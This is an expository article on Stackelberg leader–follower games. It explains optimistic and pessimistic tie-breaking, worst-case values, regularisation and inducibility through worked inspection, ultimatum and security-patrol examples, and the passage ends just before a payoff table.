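# Planning for the follower's worst best reply in leader–follower games

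## What must a leader assume when the follower has several best replies?

In a leader–follower game, the leader fixes a course of action that cannot be changed later, and the follower sees it and then does whatever serves the follower best. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used the model in 1934 to describe a market in which one dominant firm sets its output and a small firm adjusts. Researchers have since applied the model well beyond economics. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues explain in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (2009) that airport police who plan patrols are leaders in this sense, because an attacker can watch the patrols before picking a target.

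The leader plans by working out the follower's best reply to each possible action, then choosing the action whose reply leaves the leader best off. But two replies can be equally good for the follower while one is much better for the leader. The follower's payoffs don't determine which of these replies the follower will choose, so the leader has to make an assumption about that choice.

### An inspector and an inspectee

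*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) illustrates the difficulty with a small inspection game. The leader is an inspector, who can inspect or not. The follower is an inspectee, who can comply with a rule or cheat. Each cell of the table gives the inspector's payoff first and the inspectee's second.

| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |
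| Inspection | −1, 0 | −6, −9 |

The inspector loses 1 by inspecting an inspectee who complies, 10 if the inspectee cheats without being inspected, and 6 if the inspectee cheats and is inspected. The inspectee gains 1 by cheating without an inspection and loses 9 by cheating if inspected.

The inspector's *commitment* is the strategy that the inspector fixes and the inspectee observes. It need not be a single action. A *mixed strategy* gives each action a probability, and here one number describes it: the probability x of inspecting. The inspectee learns x, but not whether an inspection will happen on the day. What counts for both players is therefore the *expected payoff*, an average that weights each possible payoff by its probability. Complying pays the inspectee 0 whatever x is. Cheating pays 1 with probability 1 − x and −9 with probability x, which comes to

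(1 − x) − 9x = 1 − 10x.

The *best-reply set* of a commitment contains every reply that gives the follower the highest expected payoff against it. The inspectee's only best reply is to cheat when x is below 1/10 and to comply when x is above 1/10. At x = 1/10, both replies pay the inspectee 0, so the set contains both. A commitment with more than one best reply is a *tie*.

At the tie, the inspectee is indifferent between complying and cheating, but the inspector does much worse if the inspectee cheats. If the inspectee complies, the inspector's expected payoff is −x, or −0.1 at the tie, which is the expected cost of inspecting. If the inspectee cheats, it is −10(1 − x) − 6x = −10 + 4x, or −9.6 at the tie.

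The inspector does better by randomising than by committing to a single action. Never inspecting would give the inspector −10, since the inspectee would cheat, and always inspecting would give −1. Inspecting with probability 1/5 already gives −0.2. The inspector also benefits from going first. If both players chose at the same moment, the game would have a single Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In it, the inspector inspects with probability 1/10, the inspectee cheats with probability 1/5, and the inspector gets −2. The inspection rate is the same as at the tie, and only the inspectee's behaviour differs. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir proved in the technical report *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), and again in the 2010 article, that in a two-player game a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy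 does at least as well in equilibrium as in the simultaneous game. This is not true in general with three or more players.

### Two scores for one commitment

Write u(x, y) for the leader's expected payoff when the leader commits to x and the follower replies with y, and B(x) for the best-reply set of x. Each commitment then has two scores:

- optimistic score of x = the maximum of u(x, y) over all y in B(x)
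- worst-case score of x = the minimum of u(x, y) over all y in B(x)

The optimistic and worst-case scores agree wherever the follower has only one best reply. In the inspection game, both equal −10 + 4x when x is below 1/10 and −x when x is above it. They differ only at x = 1/10, where the follower has two best replies, the optimistic score is −0.1 and the worst-case score is −9.6. If the follower tossed a coin to choose between those replies, the inspector's expected payoff would fall between the two scores, at −4.85 for a fair coin. The two scores are therefore bounds on the inspector's expected payoff as long as the follower plays best replies.

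Under the *optimistic rule*, the leader assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and chooses the commitment with the highest optimistic score. That score is the *optimistic value*, H. In the inspection game H is −0.1, and the inspector reaches it with the commitment that makes the follower's best replies tie. Under the *pessimistic rule*, the leader assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader. The *worst-case value*, L, is the supremum of the worst-case scores, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. L is defined as a supremum because in some games, including this one, the leader can get as close to L as desired but cannot reach it.

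Salas (2024), in the lecture notes *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, describes the optimistic follower as collaborative and the pessimistic one as adversarial. "Adversarial" is perhaps too strong, because the pessimistic follower harms the leader only when doing so does not lower its own payoff. A leader who feared real hostility would play a *maximin strategy*, the commitment with the highest guaranteed payoff whatever the follower does, rational or not. For the inspector, that means always inspecting, which guarantees −6, because cheating is the worse outcome for the inspector at every x and does less damage as x grows. An inspector who assumes only that the inspectee will play a best reply can commit to x = 0.2 and count on −0.2.

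A leader who knows something about the follower's habits can take a middle course between the two extreme rules by assigning probabilities to the best replies and averaging her payoff over them. Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2024), in *Lower Stackelberg equilibria*, list this as the Bayesian approach, which leads to the intermediate Stackelberg problem. Unlike the extreme rules, it requires the leader to have some basis for the probabilities.

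### Why good plans end up on ties

Ties matter because optimising often leads the leader to one, even though an inspector who picked x at random would almost never hit 1/10 exactly.

The inspection game shows the mechanism. As long as the inspectee complies, the inspector wants to inspect as little as possible, because each visit costs something. What stops the inspector from cutting x further is that the inspectee would start to cheat, and the point at which the inspectee would start to cheat is the tie. A game in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* has the same structure. The leader chooses between a and b, the follower between c and d:

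| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader plays a with probability p, the follower gets p from c and 1 − p from d. The leader much prefers the follower to play d, which gives the leader 2 + p, so the leader raises p as long as the follower will still play d. The limit is p = 1/2, where the follower is again indifferent. There the leader gets 2.5 if the follower picks d but only 0.5 if the follower picks c. The paper assumes in a footnote that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, since otherwise the optimum would not be well defined.

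The argument extends to any finite game with mixed commitments. For each follower reply, the commitments against which it is a best reply form a region. If the follower plays that reply throughout the region, the leader's expected payoff is linear in the commitment probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. Some corners are single actions with no tie, but many others lie on the border with another reply's region, where the follower is indifferent between the two replies.

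Ties also arise when choices come in whole units. They do not occur in von Stackelberg's own model, where output is continuous and the small firm has exactly one best response to each output of the large one. Lecture slides from a University of Pisa course, *Algorithmic game theory* (2024/25), present a version in which both firms must produce whole units. The price is 10 minus total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. If the leader makes 4 units, the follower earns 2 by making either 1 unit or 2. The leader earns 8 if the follower makes 1 and 4 if it makes 2. If the leader makes 3 units, the follower's only best reply is 2 units, and the leader earns 6. An optimistic leader therefore produces 4 and a pessimistic one produces 3. The leader cannot avoid the tie by reducing output slightly from 4, because there is no whole number between 3 and 4.

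### Where the names come from

Von Stackelberg's market model needed no rule for ties between the follower's best replies. According to Başar, Bensoussan and Sethi's *Differential games with mixed leadership* (2010), Simaan and Cruz extended the solution to games with many periods in the early 1970s, and a further definition was needed because the follower might have several optimal responses. Leitmann supplied one in *On generalized Stackelberg strategies* (1978). His generalized Stackelberg strategy guarantees the leader a maximum cost, whichever "rational" response the follower chooses. This is the pessimistic rule, and Başar and colleagues still called the result the generalized Stackelberg solution in 2010.

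The more common names today are *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* for the solution under the optimistic rule and *weak Stackelberg equilibrium* for the solution under the pessimistic one, where it exists. These names can mislead, since the weak equilibrium gives the leader the firmer guarantee. Kiekintveld and colleagues credit both concepts to Leitmann and the two names to Breton and co-authors, whose *Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games* (1988) deals with dynamic games. Crediting Leitmann with both concepts seems too generous, because Leitmann's abstract defines only the guaranteed version. Caruso and colleagues, in their account of early work on the pessimistic problem, also list Molodtsov and Fedorov ahead of Leitmann. Molodtsov and Fedorov had published on two-person games with information exchange in 1973.

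Optimisation researchers study the same question in *bilevel programmes*, problems in which one decision-maker optimises subject to the constraint that another has also optimised. They call the two assumptions "optimistic" and "pessimistic". Their papers usually minimise costs instead of maximising payoffs, so the pessimistic leader faces the highest cost in the best-reply set, which corresponds to the lowest payoff in game theory. Salas points out that a bilevel programme is ill-posed without a rule for choosing among best replies, because at a tie the leader's objective has several values and is not a function.

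The optimistic rule, which assumes that followers break ties in the leader's favor, has become the default in applied work. Kiekintveld and colleagues adopt it because a strong equilibrium always exists while a weak one may not, and because most of the related literature uses it. These reasons make the rule convenient for the analyst but are not evidence that followers behave this way.

### Three doubts that are easy to confuse

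A leader who distrusts the optimistic rule may be worried about any of several things, and the worst-case score answers only one of them.

The leader knows the follower's payoffs and assumes the follower maximises them exactly. The leader is therefore unsure only about which best reply the follower will choose, and the worst-case score fully accounts for this uncertainty.

The follower may also fail to optimise exactly. If an inspector commits to x = 0.11, a little above the tie, complying is the only best reply and both scores are −0.11. But cheating lowers the inspectee's expected payoff by only 0.1, and an inspectee who overlooks so small a loss leaves the inspector with −9.56. To guard against such near-best replies, the leader must consider a wider set of follower choices than B(x). *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) recounts an earlier result on games in which players "tremble"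 onto suboptimal strategies with small probability. As that probability shrinks to zero, the equilibria of the perturbed games can converge only to Stackelberg equilibria of the original game. The result concerns mistakes that vanish in the limit, so it does not protect the inspector at x = 0.11 against an inspectee who overlooks losses up to a fixed size.

Finally, the leader may have the follower's payoffs wrong. Salas suggests that a bilevel programme can be read as the leader's own problem with a model of the follower inside it, rather than as a game, and models contain errors. Suppose that cheating without an inspection is worth 2 to the inspectee and not 1. Cheating then pays 2(1 − x) − 9x = 2 − 11x, and the tie is at x = 2/11, or about 0.18. The inspector at x = 0.11 again gets −9.56, this time against an inspectee who makes no mistake. Even tiny errors of this kind can do damage.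 Caruso and colleagues point out that under either rule, if the follower's best reply is not unique, a planner can solve a series of slightly wrong versions of a problem, with the error shrinking to zero, and the solutions can converge to a plan that does not solve the true problem.

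## Why can a worst-case plan have a best value but no best commitment?

In the inspection game, the worst-case score is −x at any inspection rate x above 1/10, so lower rates within this range are better. A rate of 0.11 scores −0.11, and a rate of 0.1001 scores −0.1001. At exactly 1/10, where cheating is also a best reply, the score drops to −9.6, and below 1/10 it is lower still.

The worst-case value L is therefore −0.1, but no rate attains it, since every rate above 1/10 does worse than some slightly lower one. The game has no weak Stackelberg equilibrium, because that would require a commitment whose worst-case score equals L.

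The drop at the tie rules out a best commitment only when the inspector also has a reason to approach the tie. Here the reason is the cost of inspecting an inspectee who complies. If those inspections were free, every rate above 1/10 would score 0, so L would be 0 and the inspector could achieve it at a rate well above the tie, such as 1/5 or 1/2.

The ultimatum game has the same structure. A proposer offers a share s of one dollar to a responder, who accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. For any s above 0, accepting is the responder's only best reply, and the proposer keeps 1 − s. At s = 0, the responder gets nothing either way, so rejecting is also a best reply and the proposer's worst-case score is 0. L is therefore one dollar, but no offer attains it.

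In some games the leader has to approach the point where the follower is indifferent from below. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses what is in effect the game from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs. The leader plays the first action with probability p. The follower switches replies at p = 1/2, so the leader earns 3 + p below that point and 1 + p above it. At p = 1/2 itself, one best reply gives the leader 3.5 and the other gives 1.5. Garrido-Merchán breaks the tie in the leader's favour, which makes p = 1/2 optimal with a value of 3.5. Under the pessimistic rule, the same commitment yields only 1.5, less than the 2 the leader would get by always playing the first action. A leader who commits to p = 0.49 is sure of 3.49 as long as the follower plays a best reply. Garrido-Merchán adds that an optimum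 on a tie makes such problems numerically delicate. For example, a rounding error that moves p from 0.5 to 0.5001 lowers the leader's payoff from 3.5 to about 1.5.

### Stepping off the tie

The usual remedy is to accept an *ε-optimal* commitment, meaning one whose worst-case score is at least L − ε, where ε is a small positive number that the leader chooses. When L is finite, such a commitment always exists, because if every score were below L − ε, L would not be the supremum.

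In the inspection game, the ε-optimal rates run from just above 0.1 up to 0.1 + ε. An inspector who picks 0.1 + ε gets exactly ε less than L, but the inspectee then strictly prefers to comply, because cheating would lower its payoff by 10ε. The last column of the table compares this with inspecting at exactly 0.1, where the inspectee is indifferent. If the inspectee cheats there with probability q, the inspector loses 9.5q on average, so 0.1 + ε is the better choice whenever q is above ε/9.5.

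| Inspection rate | Inspector's cost of stepping off (ε) | Inspectee's loss from cheating | Stepping off pays if the chance of cheating at the tie exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 950 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 in 95 |

An inspector who can set the rate precisely would need to be very sure of the inspectee's goodwill to stay at 1/10.

The same step works in any finite game with mixed commitments if the reply the leader wants is the only best reply to some commitment. Call the tie x\*, the reply y and the other commitment x′. The leader puts weight 1 − t on x\* and weight t on x′. Expected payoffs are linear in the commitment probabilities, so y now beats every other reply by at least t times its margin at x′. The leader loses t times u(x\*, y) − u(x′, y). For the inspector, x′ can be the commitment to inspect always, where complying beats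 cheating by 9 and the inspector gets −1. With t = 1/90, the inspection rate is 0.11, complying beats cheating by 0.1 and the inspector loses 0.01, as in the table. If no suitable x′ exists, L can fall below the optimistic value H.

A leader with a finite list of commitments always has a best one, because a finite list of scores has a maximum. For example, the firm that must produce whole units cannot change its output slightly to break the follower's tie, but it still has a best worst-case plan.

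### When a best worst-case commitment does exist

A continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. (In ordinary finite-dimensional space, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded.) The leader's score doesn't have to be continuous to have a maximum on such a set, as long as it never drops suddenly at the limit of a sequence of commitments. The inspector's worst-case score does drop this way at 1/10.

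The drop can occur even when payoffs are continuous. Caruso, Lignola and Morgan (2019), in *Regularization and Approximation Methods in Stackelberg Games and Bilevel Optimization*, give an example in which the leader chooses x and the follower chooses y, both between −1 and 1, without randomising. With costs converted to payoffs, the leader gets x − y and the follower gets xy. If x is negative, the follower chooses −1 and the leader gets x + 1, which rises towards 1 as x approaches 0. At x = 0 the follower is indifferent among all replies, and the worst one for the leader, y = 1, gives the leader −1. If x is positive, the follower chooses 1 and the leader gets at most 0. L is therefore 1, and again no commitment reaches it.

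A best commitment can fail to exist because the best-reply set suddenly grows at the tie. Such growth is impossible if the set is *lower semicontinuous*, which means that for every sequence of commitments converging to a commitment x, each best reply to x is the limit of best replies to the commitments in the sequence. At a rate of 1/10, "cheat" is a best reply that violates this condition. The only best reply at rates just above 1/10 is "comply", so no sequence of best replies converges to "cheat" as the rate falls to 1/10.

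If the follower's set of best replies suddenly grows at a tie, this can harm only the pessimistic leader. The worst-case score is a minimum over best replies, so a new reply can lower it, while the optimistic score is a maximum, which a new reply can raise but not lower. When payoffs are continuous and the follower's choices form a fixed compact set, a limit of best replies is itself a best reply, so the optimistic leader can't be harmed by good replies suddenly disappearing at a limit.

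Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, state a theorem that a pessimistic optimum exists if the objectives and constraints are sufficiently smooth, the set of allowed pairs of choices is non-empty and compact, and the best-reply set is lower semicontinuous. Sinha, Malo and Deb (2017), in the earlier *A Review on Bilevel Optimization*, call the optimistic position "weak" and the pessimistic one "strong", the reverse of the game-theoretic names.

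Lower semicontinuity is a strong condition. It holds when the follower always has exactly one best reply and that reply varies continuously, as in von Stackelberg's market. Salas proves it for another class of problems, with a result apparently due to Lucchetti, Mignanego and Pieri (1987). In this class the follower minimises a linear cost, and the leader can change only the linear limits on the follower's choices, not the cost coefficients. A leader who sets quotas might fit. The inspector does not, because the inspection rate changes how much the inspectee gains by cheating. Mixed commitments in finite games generally change the follower's payoffs too, so the theorem is of little help with them.

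A best commitment can still exist where the condition fails. In another example from Caruso and colleagues, the leader chooses x between −2 and 2, the follower chooses y between −1 and 1, and the leader gets x + y. The follower is indifferent among all choices when x is between −7/4 and 7/4, prefers y = 1 when x is below that range, and prefers y = −1 when x is above it. The best-reply set therefore grows suddenly at both ends of the range. But the worst-case score is x − 1 for every x from −7/4 upwards, so it does not drop at 7/4, and the leader gets the highest score of 1 at x = 2.

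### Widening the follower's reply set

When a problem has no best worst-case commitment, researchers often solve a slightly different problem that does have one. They call this *regularisation*. Loridan and Morgan developed the approach for pessimistic problems in a series of papers that Caruso and colleagues survey. Loridan and Morgan add every *near-best reply* to the best-reply set, meaning any reply that leaves the follower less than a stated amount δ worse off than a best reply would. They then score each commitment by the worst reply in the larger set.

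In the inspection game, suppose the inspectee can only comply or cheat outright. Above the tie at x = 0.1, cheating gives the inspectee 10x − 1 less than complying, so it remains a near-best reply until x reaches 0.1 + δ/10. At that rate, cheating is no longer a near-best reply, and the inspector scores −0.1 − δ/10. Higher rates only lower this score, so the inspector now has a best commitment. With δ = 0.1, for example, it is a rate of 0.11.

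The definition has to use "less than δ", not "at most δ". With "at most", cheating would count at a rate of exactly 0.1 + δ/10 but not above it, so the inspector would face the original problem at a new rate. With "less than", a reply that counts at x is below the limit by some margin, so it also counts at every commitment close enough to x. Caruso and colleagues show that this strict version makes the reply set lower semicontinuous under continuity and regularity conditions. The "at most" version needs a further condition, roughly that the follower's cost has no flat stretches except at its minimum.

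Lignola and Morgan (2016), in *Inner Regularizations and Viscosity Solutions for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*, proved without assuming convexity that the best score in the widened problem tends to L as δ shrinks to zero. Adding replies can never raise a worst-case score, so the leader never gets more than L in the widened problem. For any ε-optimal commitment of the original problem, the near-best replies approach the best replies as δ shrinks, so the commitment's score in the widened problem rises to a limit of at least L − ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the best score must tend to L.

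As δ shrinks, the commitments that solve the widened problems may converge. Lignola and Morgan call the limit a *viscosity solution* and propose it as a substitute for the missing optimum. But a leader should not simply play it. In the inspection game, the limit is a rate of 1/10, where the worst-case score is −9.6.

A worked example in Caruso and colleagues has the same feature. The leader minimizes x + y, the follower minimizes xy, and x cannot be negative. For a small tolerance δ, the leader's best commitment in the widened problem is √δ, which keeps the leader's value at or below −1 + 2√δ. With δ = 0.01, the leader commits to 0.1 and gets a value of at most −0.8. As δ shrinks, the commitment tends to 0 and the value tends to −1, yet a leader who commits to 0 could get a value as high as 1. The viscosity solution shows where the good commitments lie, and the leader should use one found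 with a positive δ. Keeping δ fixed as a safety margin leads to the *robust Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which protection against near-best replies is itself the goal.

A second family of methods changes the follower's objective but keeps the definition of a best reply. Tikhonov regularisation adds a small penalty on large choices, and proximal regularisation adds a small penalty on moving away from an earlier choice. With suitable convexity, the follower then has only one best reply, which makes the leader's problem easier to solve. But the added term also decides how the follower breaks ties, so even a tiny term can greatly change the answer. Caruso and colleagues consider a leader who chooses x to minimise x + y and a follower who chooses y but is indifferent between all choices, with both numbers between −1 and 1. The leader's best worst-case value is 0. If the follower instead minimises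 y/n, the follower chooses y = −1 however large n is, and the leader can reach −2. A leader who wants protection against every best reply should therefore widen the reply set rather than change the follower's objective.

### Why the follower is kind in equilibrium

Game theorists also study the problem without fixing a tie-breaking rule in advance. In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, the follower plans a best reply to every possible commitment, including those the leader does not make. The leader then chooses the commitment that gives it the highest payoff given this plan. The follower may break ties in the leader's favor at one commitment and against the leader at another.

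Von Stengel and Zamir's Theorem 13 establishes that L is always the leader's payoff in some subgame-perfect equilibrium, even when no weak Stackelberg equilibrium exists. One way to see this is to construct the equilibrium:

1. Take a sequence of commitments whose worst-case scores rise to L, and pair each with the best reply that is worst for the leader.
2. Because the strategy sets are compact, some of these pairs converge to a commitment x\* and a reply y\*. Continuity makes y\* a best reply to x\* and makes the leader's payoff from the pair equal to L.
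3. Let the follower's plan be to answer x\* with y\*, and to answer every other commitment with the best reply that is worst for the leader.
4. The leader gets L from x\* and at most L from anything else, so x\* is an optimal choice.

In the inspection game, x\* is 1/10 and y\* is to comply. The inspectee breaks this tie in the inspector's favour, so the inspector gets exactly −0.1, which she could only approach under the pessimistic rule. Whenever no commitment attains L under the pessimistic rule, the follower's reply to x\* must likewise be better for the leader than the follower's worst best reply.

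The inspection game has no equilibrium in which the inspectee cheats with positive probability q at the tie, where the inspection rate is 1/10. The inspector's payoff there is −0.1 − 9.5q, and a slightly higher rate does better. If q is 0.02, the inspector gets −0.29 at the tie and −0.11 at a rate of 0.11. A rate of 0.105 is better still, and any rate above 1/10 does worse than one slightly closer to 1/10, so the inspector has no best choice. By the same reasoning, the ultimatum game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts.

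This argument explains why theorists can use the optimistic rule at such a tie without assuming that followers are generous, but it gives a real follower no reason to be kind. The inspectee is indifferent at the tie, so cheating is not a mistake. The inspector could prevent the loss by choosing a slightly higher rate beforehand, but cannot change the rate after committing to 1/10. An inspector who finds the argument persuasive should therefore commit to a rate slightly above 1/10, since the argument depends on being able to do so.

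The conclusion also depends on the leader being able to make arbitrarily small adjustments. If the inspector must choose a whole percentage, the game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the inspectee would cheat at 10 per cent and the inspector chooses 11 per cent. If the proposer must offer whole cents, the responder can plan to reject an offer of nothing, and gains a cent by doing so because the proposer then offers one cent. Both followers are rational. The leader loses only 0.01 in either game, so the prediction about the leader's payoff is much more accurate than the prediction about what the follower does at the tie.

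## When does the tie-breaking rule change what the leader can secure?

An inspector who raises the inspection rate slightly above the tie at 1/10 loses almost nothing and makes complying the inspectee's only best reply. In some games the leader cannot break the tie this way, because the reply the leader hopes for is a best reply at a tie but never the *only* best reply, whatever the leader commits to. The optimistic value H then depends on a choice that the leader cannot bring about, and the worst-case value L can be much lower.

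### Best-reply regions

The *best-reply region* of a reply y, written X(y), is the set of commitments against which y is a best reply. In the inspection game, the region of "cheat" contains the inspection rates from 0 to 1/10, and the region of "comply" contains those from 1/10 to 1.

A leader with three actions has a triangle of possible commitments, with one action at each corner. The follower's expected payoff from any reply is linear in the leader's probabilities, so the commitments that leave the follower indifferent between two replies lie on a straight line, unless the two replies always give the follower the same payoff. The commitments to which a given reply is best form a convex polygon, bounded by these lines and the triangle's edges. With more actions, these regions are *polytopes*, which are polygons generalised to any number of dimensions. The regions together cover every commitment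 because the follower always has a best reply.

Some regions are thin, such as a line across the triangle or a single corner. The *margin* of a reply y determines whether its region can be thin. It is the largest amount by which y can beat the follower's next-best reply, over all the leader's commitments.

- If the margin is positive, y is the only best reply to some commitment. Such a reply is *inducible*. Its region has thickness, because a small enough change in the commitment cannot wipe out a positive margin.
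- If the margin is negative, y is never a best reply and its region is empty.
- If the margin is exactly zero, y is a best reply somewhere but always shares the position with another reply.

In the inspection game, complying has a margin of 9, which the inspector reaches by always inspecting, and cheating has a margin of 1, at a rate of 0. (The smaller of these is the game's *inducibility gap*, Δ, which matters when followers make small mistakes.)

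The follower's payoff table also shows which replies are not inducible. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, the margin of y is zero or negative exactly when some other reply, or some mixture of other replies, gives the follower at least as high a payoff as y against each of the leader's actions. This alternative *weakly dominates* y if its payoff is strictly higher against at least one action, and is *payoff-equivalent* to y if its payoff is always the same.

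### Why an inducible reply is almost as good as a promised one

The inspector's small move away from the tie works for any inducible reply. Suppose y is one of the best replies to x and the only best reply to x′. If the leader mixes a little of x′ into x, y becomes the only best reply. By making the share of x′ small enough, the leader can get a payoff as close to u(x, y) as desired.

L is therefore at least u(x, y) for every inducible reply y and every x in its region, including the commitments on the border.

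The leader can't secure more than the best of these, provided that no two replies are payoff-equivalent. To see why, take any commitment x. A finite number of thin regions can't fill the space around x, so commitments arbitrarily close to x belong to thick regions. There are only finitely many thick regions and each contains its own border, so x itself belongs to one of them. Some inducible reply is thus among the best replies to x, and the worst-case score of x is at most what the leader gets from that reply. Putting the two halves together gives

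L = the maximum of u(x, y) over all inducible y and all x in X(y).

H is the same maximum taken over all replies. L is therefore the payoff an optimistic leader would expect after removing the replies that are not inducible.

### From a single value to an interval

Von Stengel and Zamir analysed all finite two-player games with mixed commitments in this way. In the simplest case, every reply that is ever a best reply is inducible. Both maxima are then taken over the same set of replies, so L = H, and the leader gets this payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

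The tie-breaking rule can change what the leader can secure if a weakly dominated reply is a best reply to some leader strategy. Suppose the leader chooses T or B and the follower chooses left or right, with the payoffs below (leader's first).

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| T | 9, 9 | 0, 9 |
| B | 5, 6 | 5, 7 |

Let p be the probability that the leader plays T. The follower gets the same payoff from both replies against T and one more from right against B, so right beats left by 1 − p on average. Left is therefore a best reply only at p = 1, and its region is that single point. An optimistic leader plays T and expects the follower to choose left, which gives the leader 9, so H = 9. But the follower does equally well by choosing right, and the leader then gets 0.

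If the leader moves slightly off the tie, to p = 0.99, the follower's only best reply is right, and the leader gets 5(1 − p), or just 0.05. This payoff rises as p falls, reaching 5 at p = 0, where the leader plays B. So L is 5, and the leader can secure it only at p = 0, the opposite end of the range from the optimistic plan.

This game has a weak Stackelberg equilibrium because B reaches L exactly. The inspection game has none, even though L and H are equal there. Whether a best worst-case commitment exists is therefore independent of whether the tie-breaking rule affects the leader's value.

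Every payoff from 5 to 9 is possible for the leader in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game. If the follower answers T with left with probability λ, the leader's payoff from T is 9λ, so T is at least as good as B whenever λ is at least 5/9. In general, suppose the follower answers the optimistic commitment by mixing the best reply that is best for the leader with the one that is worst, and answers every other commitment with the best reply that is worst for the leader. The mix can be chosen to give the leader any payoff from L to H at the optimistic commitment, and the leader has no better alternative because every other commitment gives at most L.

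Von Stengel and Zamir proved that both ends of the leader's payoff interval under commitment are at least as high as the corresponding ends of the leader's payoff range when both players choose at once. This remains true if that range includes *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. In the game above, the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous version also give the leader anything from 5 to 9, so moving first brings no certain gain. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) measures what leadership is worth by the lower end of the interval under commitment, which it calls the "commitment value".

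### Replies that the follower cannot tell apart

If two replies pay the follower the same against every action of the leader, neither is inducible, yet their shared region can be thick. The leader can steer the follower to the pair but has no influence over the choice within it. Consider this game:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | −2, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

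Left and centre give the follower the same payoff, and both are best replies when the probability p of T is at least 1/2. If p is below 1/2, the follower chooses right and the leader gets 0. An optimistic leader plays T, hopes the follower will choose left, and expects a payoff of 4.

A pessimistic leader must assume the follower will choose whichever of left and centre is worse for the leader. Left gives the leader 6p − 2, which rises with p, and centre gives 4 − 3p, which falls. Both equal 2 at p = 2/3. At any other commitment that rules out right, one of the two gives less than 2. L is therefore 2, H is 4, and the equilibrium payoffs fill the interval between them.

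The general formula for L treats payoff-equivalent replies as one group. The leader chooses which group to aim for, then a commitment within that group's region, and the follower picks the reply in the group that is worst for the leader. L is therefore a "max-max-min" value. The follower's choice within the group can change which kind of plan is best. In the game above, the leader randomises to hedge between left and centre, whereas the inspector randomises to influence the inspectee's choice.

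### Why the two values usually agree

In the game with values 9 and 5, adding 0.01 to both of the follower's payoffs from left makes left the only best reply to T, so L and H are both 9. If we subtract 0.01 instead, left is never a best reply, and L and H are both 5. L and H differ only when left and right give the follower exactly the same payoff against T.

The same holds in every finite game. L and H can differ only if some reply has a margin of exactly zero. Adding a constant to all of the follower's payoffs from that reply raises its margin by that constant, so with everything else fixed, only one constant makes the margin zero. Any other constant makes the reply either inducible or never best. The payoff tables with a zero margin therefore have zero volume in the space of all tables. If the follower's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, L = H with probability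 one.

As Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) explain in *Pure or Unstable*, this result shows that in almost every game, for any ε > 0, the leader can find a commitment that guarantees at least H − ε whichever best reply the follower chooses. That commitment is generally not the optimistic one, which may still leave the follower with tied best replies, and the result does not show that followers break such ties in the leader's favor.

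The equality of L and H is of limited help to a leader who knows the follower's payoffs only approximately. The two altered games above differ by 0.02 in the follower's payoffs, and L equals H in each, but the leader can secure 9 in one and only 5 in the other. A leader who can't tell which game it is doesn't know whether L is 9 or 5.

### When ties are part of the model

The "almost all" result assumes that each entry in the follower's payoff table can vary freely. Many models don't allow this. In a *satisfaction game*, for example, the follower gets 1 if a payoff reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. These payoffs can't change by small amounts, and exact ties are common.

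Bulinski and colleagues construct a family of these games. With particular numbers, the original game and its satisfaction version look like this:

| | Original: left | Original: right | Satisfaction: left | Satisfaction: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |

In the original game both replies are inducible, and L and H are both 2.5. The leader can get arbitrarily close to 2.5 by playing T with probability just under 1/2, where the follower still strictly prefers right. With a threshold of 1, the follower is indifferent between payoffs of 1 and 2, so left is the only best reply unless the leader plays B for certain. At B the follower is indifferent between left and right, and the leader gets 1 from left or 2 from right. H therefore falls to 2 and L to 1.

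Bulinski and colleagues use the fall in H to refute an earlier conjecture that switching to satisfaction payoffs never lowers the leader's optimistic value. The same example shows that a threshold can create a gap. This gap comes from the follower's payoffs, so changing the leader's payoffs without changing their order does not close it.

The argument for stepping off a tie also depends on the follower maximising an expected payoff, which is linear in the probabilities. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) drops this assumption and lets players dislike risk. In one of its examples, the only optimistic solution has the leader and the follower both randomising with probability 1/2. At every other commitment where the follower has a unique best reply, the follower plays one action for certain. These replies can't converge to the even mixture, so the leader can't induce it even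 approximately.

### Patrols that come in bundles

Security games are the best-studied case in which the optimistic value overstates what the leader can secure. A defender randomly assigns guards or patrols to targets, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks one target. The defender often can't choose targets individually because each patrol follows a *schedule*, a fixed set of targets such as a series of connecting flights for a team of air marshals.

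Security-game researchers had mostly defended the optimistic rule by arguing that the leader can break a tie in its favor by changing its strategy slightly. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, trace the first explicit use of this argument in security games to a 2009 paper by Kiekintveld and colleagues, and show that it can fail when schedules restrict the defender. They point out that deployed systems already used the optimistic rule, including ARMOR at Los Angeles airport and IRIS for the US Federal Air Marshals. If the rule overstates what the defender can secure, an agency that trusts the inflated value might buy too few patrols, or the wrong kind.

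Their main example has one patrol and four targets. *Inducible Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018), a shorter paper by the same group, gives the payoffs:

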